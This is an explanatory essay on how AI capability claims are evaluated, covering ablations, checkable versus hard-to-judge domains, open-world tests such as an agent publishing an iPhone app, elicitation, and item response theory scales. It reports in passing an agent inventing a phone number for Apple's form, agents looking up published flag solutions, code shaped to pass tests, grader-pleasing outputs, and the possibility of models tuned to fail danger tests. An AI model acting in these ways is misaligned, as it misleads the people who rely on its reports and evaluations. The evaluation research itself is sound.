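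Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with defending agents will stay challenging because better models will improve both attackers and defenders. This is plausible, and AISI found that a fixed range can become too easy within months. One of the companies behind the study sells cyber ranges, though, and would benefit if customers wanted a new kind. Adding defenders also means that the test's difficulty changes whenever someone upgrades them, so an attacker's score could stay at 50% for years while its abilities improved greatly. To measure its progress, evaluators would also have to keep testing it against the same old defender.

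### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to find out what a kind of help contributes is to remove it while keeping the model, tasks, scoring rule, budget and number of runs the same. Semgrep's comparison of whole files and single functions comes close to this. AISLE's test gave more context but also used a different set of models, so it can't simply serve as a third level on the same scale. DeepSeek R1, which both firms tested, found the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's test and no more than half the time in Semgrep's. The extra context may explain that, but so might differences in the prompt, the scoring or the version of the model.

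Evaluators can report the success rate at every level of difficulty, not just one. Suppose two systems each find 80% of flaws when they see only the faulty function. When they see the whole file, one finds 70% and the other 5%. A developer could truthfully advertise 80% for both, but only the first would be much use to someone who doesn't know where the flaw is. The level at which a system's success rate collapses shows which part of the work someone else had been doing for it.

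AISI treats the token budget as a continuous variable, plotting the number of steps completed on The Last Ones against the number of tokens used, with the best and worst runs at each point. The plot shows, as a single score would not, that Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Its average of 22 steps is therefore a minimum for what it could complete with more tokens.

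Changing one feature at a time can still mislead when features affect each other. These invented success rates show how:

| | Without tools for running code | With tools for running code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 5% | 60% |
| Faulty function alone | 80% | 90% |

Isolating the function adds 75 percentage points for a model without tools, but only 30 for a model with tools, because it can use them to find the right place itself. A researcher who tested only models without tools would conclude that models are nearly useless on whole files. Semgrep's results may therefore not apply well to Anthropic's claim, since Semgrep used a simple prompt and Anthropic's scaffold let Mythos run code.

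Testing every combination avoids the problem, but the number of tests grows quickly. A demonstration with seven features, each with an easy and a hard version, has 2^7 = 128 possible settings. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting point requires testing only eight. A reasonable compromise is to do this twice, starting once from the developer's own setting and once from the setting closest to real use. If switching a feature between its easy and hard versions changes performance by very different amounts from the two starting points, that feature interacts with others, and the evaluator can use the remaining tests on combinations that include it.

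Each level of help also needs some test cases where there is nothing to find. AISLE's repaired function was such a case for the level with the most help. Nobody ran the same check on whole files, where a model has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Without such cases, a system that is only reporting more problems can appear to cope well with less help.

Evaluators also have to check that the help they removed is gone. On one of the practice networks used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags. The researchers then discovered that the agents had looked up published solutions online, and could confirm only 14 of the flags as legitimate. An agent with internet access may find the hints that the evaluator meant to withhold, and often the evaluator can tell only by checking a log of what the agent read.

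## Does success in a convenient domain carry over to others?

Cybersecurity, mathematics and programming are convenient domains because it is easy to check whether an attempt worked, even when the task is extremely hard. A program can confirm in seconds that an attacking agent has captured a flag on a practice network. Lean can check a proof, and automatic tests can check whether software does its job.

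Easy checking helps the developer most during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training software adjusts it so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. If a program can check the attempts, the developer can use millions of them without paying anyone to read them. Easy checking also helps when the model is in use, because it can discard failed answers and try again. It also lets other people verify the result themselves.

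### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected that number to grow only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, recounts that Lean had checked the AI's proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

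The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, came out in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems on which GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% in each run.

People had failed at some of these problems for decades, so the tasks weren't easy. Some of the checking also required people, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. That step matters because 50 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems were correct only under a reading Erdős can't have meant.

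### Judging research proposals

Much valuable work has no equivalent of Lean. A researcher choosing between two projects can't look up which will turn out better, and may not know even years later. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of choice in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that researcher scored higher.

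Such work is inconvenient for training because the labels take so long to produce. By Baig and colleagues' timings, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each usable pair, whereas a proof checker can mark a very large number of attempts in an hour.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

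With only 92 pairs, luck could produce much of the spread between models. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its gap to the researchers also looks real. A standard calculation puts it between about 4 and 30 points, though the true range is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

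Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, although it had broken into AISI's hardest practice network in all 12 runs.

Some of the models' errors came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which both the models and the researchers had been told not to do. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about a quarter right on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question. Models scored 17 points higher on those 18 when they could not see the question. A developer might be able to correct a bias like this fairly easily, so it is poor evidence of a deep inability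 to judge research.

The comparison with people also has a weakness. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as chance. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements but the models could not. A co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought both sides had too little to work with, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

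The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model that had merely picked up the fashions of the field would score higher than one whose judgement differed from the researchers' but was equally good.

### Research with a score attached

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave a very different picture of AI's research judgement. It used eight problems in AI development with outcomes that a program could score, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor, a chip used for AI computing.

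At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits and with the same AI coder. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt as the standard and measured how much less computing a model needed to match it. If a model takes 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. It therefore probably beat the best expert attempts, though perhaps not by much.

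The two studies use the word "taste" for different skills. TASTE tests choosing a project, while TasteVal tests choosing experiments once the project and the measure of success are fixed. In TasteVal, the model saw the result of each experiment before planning the next, whereas in TASTE it judged without feedback. The studies also tested mostly different models. Their contrasting results fit the idea that checkable work is easier for AI, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from checking.

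Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, which may overstate progress on research in general. Even within their test, the rate of progress depends on the measure. The computing multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while models' final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months.

A cleaner comparison keeps the work the same and changes only how it is scored. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has done this with software tasks, where a colleague might send back code that passes every test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that success "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

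### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance jobs, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that a client would find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months.

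Part of that rise may come from better working conditions. The later agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Even so, AI clearly became more useful at work that no simple program can mark, though it still failed at five out of six projects.

The Center for AI Safety then tried to make this work checkable by building an AI judge to replace the human ones. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then overrated two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

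One architecture project shows how an automatic judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but opening and inspecting it takes the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lacked. A developer who advertised the automatic scores would have overstated the AI models' success two- or threefold.

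In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Computers, cars and unfamiliar rooms

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also compared rates of progress in different domains, using nine existing benchmarks. It estimated the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. In science questions, contest mathematics and software, the best models could handle tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and that length was doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, the tasks they could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter, but their length was growing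 at a similar rate.

If the length doubles every four months, a 50-fold gap takes just under two years to cross. The same data can therefore make computer use look hopelessly far behind or only late, depending on whether the gap is given as a ratio or as time.

Ease of checking can't explain this gap, because the computer-use benchmarks can also be scored easily and automatically. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, traces 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR notes that clicking may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read the underlying structure of a web page.

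AI systems have since become better at using computers. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73%, typically taking under two minutes a task. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. A large part of the old weakness has gone, but the tasks have changed, so this score doesn't establish that the model has caught up with people.

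Tesla's driving software was the only physical system in METR's comparison, and it improved much more slowly than the others, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Driving has a fairly clear sign of failure, such as a human having to take over. But a car can't quickly attempt the same junction a million times, and a mistake may injure someone. A clear sign of failure speeds up learning only if the system can also make repeated attempts quickly and safely.

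Household robots have an advantage in familiar rooms. A robot that has practised in one kitchen, for example, may have learned where the drawers are. To measure this advantage, an evaluator has to give the same robot the same chores in rooms it trained in and in rooms it has never seen, and report a success rate for each. A video shot in the developer's own test kitchen can provide at most one of those rates.

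### Three explanations of the gap

One explanation is that AI succeeds first in checkable domains and others follow. Gains on freelance work and computer use support this, as do results on judgement-heavy problems in genomics, the study of complete sets of genes. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports a pass rate of 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-5 scored below 5% when work on the original version of the test began. The improvement is large, although OpenAI made both the models and the test, and the two scores come from different versions of it.

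TASTE is the main evidence against this explanation, because models that had improved greatly elsewhere still scored near chance. But the rerun came only about three months after the August test, and 92 pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement. METR's comparison is also inconclusive, because it included too few domains where AI was weak to show whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

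Others suspect that training on checkable rewards teaches a model to satisfy checks and little else, and that this limit will last. The author's reply to comments on TASTE argues that if practice on one hard-to-verify test transferred well to others, models would probably be much stronger already. It also describes as uncertain whether good judgement in checkable research would carry over to research that nobody can check. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with training that rewarded the model for pleasing graders.

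A present weakness is not good evidence of a lasting limit. ARC Prize predicted that AI would go on needing more moves than people to solve ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has now matched human efficiency. The failed prediction is a reason for caution about forecasting limits in general, but it doesn't show that AI will overcome this weakness, because a program can score those puzzles. Developers can also train on human preferences, as TASTE's labels would allow, so AI might overcome the weakness even if checkable rewards do have a lasting limit.

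The evidence best fits the view that the gap varies by task and that ease of checking is only one cause. Some easily checked work was still hard for models in 2026. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked which step first used each part. The answers were trivial to mark, but in May the best models got only about 40% right.

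AI performance on freelance jobs is just as uneven. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Someone who wants to know whether AI can transcribe music will therefore learn little from seeing it prove the Riemann hypothesis, and not much more from seeing it make a good illustration.

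## When is an easy setting the right one to test in?

In 2026, AI proved theorems in a domain that suited it, and the favorable domain doesn't make the theorems any less true. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do something at all has no reason to make the task harder than necessary. One genuine success is enough to show that it can, so the evaluator can provide the best tools, a generous budget and help with anything that isn't being tested. Extra obstacles would only make a rare success easier to miss.

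A capability that works under ideal conditions today may soon work widely. Mythos only sometimes completed its attack on AISI's weakly defended practice network, but later the same year GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better defended one every time. A company that took the first successes seriously had a few more months to prepare than one that waited until attacks succeeded every time.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks are poorly suited to giving this kind of early warning. A benchmark measures average performance over many tasks, and it is impractical to spend thousands of dollars and a helper's time on each of several hundred. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, help it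 past incidental obstacles, and then study its logs.

Favourable settings are most useful in tests for danger. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if it usually fails when badly prompted, because a determined attacker will try many prompts. METR gave two further reasons in guidelines from March 2024. Someone might steal the model and retrain it. Its developer might also have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which an evaluator is more likely to detect by working hard to bring it out.

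The early-warning argument assumes that the favourable conditions will spread. A better scaffold can reach every user within weeks, but experts can't give every user a week of their attention, so a success that depended on such help is a much weaker warning.

### Which failures count

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes writing better prompts, adding tools, allowing more reasoning and training the model further. An evaluator can't do all of this for every task, so they have to decide which failures to fix and which to accept as limits of the model. METR's guidelines sort these failures as follows.

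| Kind of failure | Examples | What to do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| "Spurious" | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| "Real" | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, or forgets its goal | Let the failure stand |
| "Tradeoff" | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or let it stand after trying to cure it on practice tasks |

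Evaluators should also try to fix the real failures beforehand, on practice tasks separate from the final test. METR suggests identifying a spurious failure by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is. A model that errs in both directions may be unable to judge difficulty.

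Counting a refusal as a success is right if the worry is that someone could steal the model and train it not to refuse. It would be wrong in an advertisement, because a refusal is no use to a customer. Scores from this procedure therefore estimate the most a model could do, and users should expect less. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

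### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues' CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) first tested whether an agent could get an app into Apple's App Store. Others had already tested agents' coding thoroughly, so the team asked for a simple app and focused on the rest of the publishing process, such as security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, and Apple's forms and review.

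The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold for long-running tasks. It had extensive control of a virtual Mac and accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. It could freely hand over obstacles like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The team first did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up, and stopped each before any contact with Apple's review system. The preparation took about eight hours of people's time and $50.

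In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. The essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains why.

| What a person did | How the team classified it |
|---|---|
| Dealt with a two-factor login prompt, which Apple stops software from approving | Apple's requirements |
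| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's requirements |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's requirements |
| Restarted OpenClaw after a crash | Fault in the set-up |
| Helped when the agent couldn't find login details that the team had given it | The agent's own failure |

The team acknowledges that blaming the set-up for the crash was a judgement call. The last row is also debatable. Kapoor and colleagues describe the lost login details as a memory management problem rather than a gap in capability, and the agent did recover once someone prompted it. But METR's guidelines list trouble using earlier information among the real failures.

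A more worrying error led to no intervention because the team only found it later, in the logs. Apple's review form required a phone number, and the agent made up one reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. The team suspects that their warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged this. The number of interventions is therefore an incomplete measure of how well an agent works alone, since an agent can keep it low by inventing information.

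The app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the App Store page has formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so approval is only a rough sign of quality.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

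Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent came very close to automating the whole process and that app stores should prepare for floods of spam. They told Apple four weeks before they published. One success is enough to justify the warning about spam, because a spammer whose agent failed nine times in ten could still submit ten apps for every one accepted, at a cost of about $250 plus the checking. But a business with one important app to publish would need to know the success rate, which a single run can't establish.

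The team warns that tests like this one show what an agent can do but not how reliably it does it, and that they can't be used to rank models. The run also didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, a difficult part of the job, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this run and ten earlier experiments by others. Evaluators should state which capability they are measuring and what a success would imply, and record when, why and how people intervened. They should do dry runs first, analyse and publish the logs, and report the cost. They should also have a second system watch for problems during the run, which might have caught the phone number.

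### One compiler, two verdicts

The advice to state the capability comes partly from arguments about a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026 Carlini, who works at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

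The agents wrote all of the compiler's code, but they had a lot of help. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept them on track. When all 16 got stuck on the same Linux bug, he had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files and left the rest to the new one. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug. This only works for a language that already has a trustworthy compiler.

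Kapoor and colleagues report that reactions were polarised. Enthusiasts saw agents doing months of expert work in days. Critics found the compiler worse than what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The code it generated ran less efficiently than code from GCC with every optimisation turned off, and users complained that it could not compile "hello world", a beginner's program, without extra set-up.

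These judgements are compatible because they concern different claims. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can produce software people should rely on. Kapoor and colleagues think the argument would have been clearer if Anthropic had said it was testing only the first claim. This is a little harsh on Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find what models can "just barely achieve" and listed the compiler's faults himself, though only long after an opening that announces a compiler able to build Linux.

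In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, calls the project a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubts that the compiler will do well beyond them.

The project is more informative as an early warning when Carlini compares several models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that could compile Linux.

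### Settings that are too hard

An evaluator can also make failure more likely than it would be in the use the claim describes, sometimes through small technical choices. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a digest of AI research, reports that OpenAI changed two settings on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves from view. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as many tokens.

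ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result "real and useful" but kept such settings out of its verified scores. It gives every system the same plain set-up so that no developer can tailor software to the puzzles. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it can badly underestimate what a given system can do. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, proposed a reasonable compromise that would allow settings any customer can use, if the developer reports them and their cost, but not software built specially for the puzzles.

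Academic researchers often test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers, published from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

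The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't include test dates. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

Papers also leave out how well equipped the models were. Of the full texts on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% reported whether this feature was on. Small handicaps can add up. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.9^9, or about 39%, of its performance. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

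Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions a better model would overturn. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of it. Outdated models are still a bigger problem for the negative papers. Today's models can probably do any task a 2023 model could, but the older model's failure at a task is weak evidence that they would fail too.

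Companies have reason to want high scores at a product launch but low scores on danger tests, where a low score can spare them expensive safeguards. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that companies' danger tests brought out too little of what models could do at the time. Google DeepMind, for example, first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, and later about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's computer-security tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model was not dangerous, but the original tests couldn't have established that.

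Stein-Perlman admits he cherry-picked these examples, so they show how large the error can be, but not how common it is. He also complained that the companies rarely said what result would have worried them. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model not dangerous.

### What a failure can show

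Failing an easy test can almost rule out a capability, but with poor elicitation the failure is very weak evidence. Suppose a faulty set-up makes a capable system fail 90% of the time and an incapable one fail 99% of the time. An observer who put the chance that the system is capable at 30% would lower it only to 28% after seeing it fail.

A success in an easy setting shows only that the system can do the task with the help it was given. A failure despite every reasonable advantage is strong evidence that the system can't do the task, and it would be surprising if it did better with less help.

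CRUX's second study, which MINT also describes, comes close to such a failure. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions from two unpublished research papers. They completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had misjudged what a publishable result would require and responded unimaginatively when a research design turned out to be flawed.

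Two failures in two tries would not by themselves rule out a true success rate of up to 84%. The evidence is stronger than that because a different model in a different scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways, so a quirk of one set-up is unlikely to explain the failures. METR's guidelines recommend a similar check, in which a second team tries to improve the result significantly. They also treat failure on relatively easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation, but the agents' competent engineering is evidence against that explanation here. The limit has still been shown only for the models of July 2026, and later models would have to fail the same test before anyone could extend it to them.

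## How can tasks of unequal difficulty be put on one scale?

In the CRUX studies, one agent published an app and other agents failed to answer research questions. The second task was much harder, so these results don't show that the agents attempting it were worse. The same problem arises whenever two developers report success rates on different tasks. Difficulty normalization means adjusting results for how hard the tasks or conditions were, so that people can compare them.

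### Ability and difficulty

Examiners face this problem when students sit different papers. One of their tools is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together. In a common version, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, because the natural logarithm of the odds of success is a(θ − b).

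Suppose a = 1 for every task. System A succeeds at 90% of tasks of difficulty −1. Its odds are 9 to 1 and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so its ability is 2.2 units above −1, or about 1.2. System B succeeds at 60% of tasks of difficulty 1.5. Its odds are 1.5 to 1, the logarithm is 0.4, and its ability is about 1.9. The system with the lower score therefore has the higher ability. The formula also predicts how each would do on the other's tasks:

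| | Tasks of difficulty −1 | Tasks of difficulty 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 1.2) | 90% (observed) | 42% (predicted) |
| System B (ability 1.9) | 95% (predicted) | 60% (observed) |

The value of *a* determines how strong the evidence from a single result is. If *a* is 3, a system one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time and a system one unit below it succeeds 5% of the time. A pass is then about 20 times as likely from the better system, a likelihood ratio of 20. If *a* is 0.2, the success rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio is only 1.2. A result on a task with a low *a* is therefore weak evidence, however hard the task is.

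### Why results need something in common

The two difficulties were given in the example, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate them from the same results as the abilities. Only the difference θ − b affects the prediction. If the evaluator assumed that B's tasks were five units harder and B five units more able, every prediction about B on those tasks would stay the same. So if A and B attempted separate tasks, and no other system attempted both sets, their scores are compatible with any gap in ability.

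A and B can be compared through a third system that attempts both sets of tasks. Suppose system C succeeds at 73% of A's tasks and 18% of B's. Its log-odds of success are 1.0 and −1.5, so B's tasks are 2.5 units harder. If the two sets were equally hard, A would be 1.8 units ahead of B. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, B is ahead by 0.7. Tasks that both A and B attempted would also make the comparison possible.

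A link like this can be weak. If C attempted only 50 tasks from each set, chance could shift the 2.5 by about one unit either way, which is more than B's lead. C might also be unusually good at one kind of task. If its developer had trained it on tasks like A's, those tasks would seem easier than they are, and A would seem less able than it is.

A result on a task that only the system's developer has run has no link to results on other tasks. The task's difficulty is unknown, so the result could equally well come from a brilliant system on a hard task or a mediocre system on an easy one. The developer can solve this by releasing the task for others to try, or by running well-known older systems on it under the same conditions and publishing those results.

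### A common scale for benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who used their scale to look for inflated scores, built it by applying nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The method uses average scores because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks.

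Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairings. The missing scores matter less than their number suggests, because few benchmarks are informative about every model. An early model like GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun puzzles in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores at once. Since only differences matter, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 and measured everything else relative to those values.

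GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. These numbers mean nothing by themselves, so Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting differences in score as jumps between familiar models. For example, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One number can't fully describe a model that writes code well but reads images badly. Ho and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether the simplest approach would be informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in the real scores. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second pattern he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. The single number therefore summarizes general progress well, but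 someone choosing a model to read medical charts should look at results on similar tasks.

The scale also reflects differences in how people tested the models. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, and when a model had several scores from different set-ups, Ho and colleagues took the highest. A model that many people have tried to get high scores from will therefore tend to look better than an equally capable one that few have tested.

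Guessing also distorts the scale. The formula lets scores fall to zero, but a model that guesses at random will get about 25% on questions with four options. With a slope of 1, that score places the model only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its scores on other benchmarks would have to correct that estimate.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

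METR compares tasks by how long they take people, a scale most people find easier to picture than a capability score such as 2.65. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a set rate, such as 50%. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI system, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version with 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

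METR then runs each AI system on the tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(human time)

Item response theory can put tasks on one scale, with the logarithm of the time they take humans as a proxy for difficulty. Suppose a system has even odds of success on two-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length halves its odds. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

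The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI system's abilities can also be uneven even within software, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

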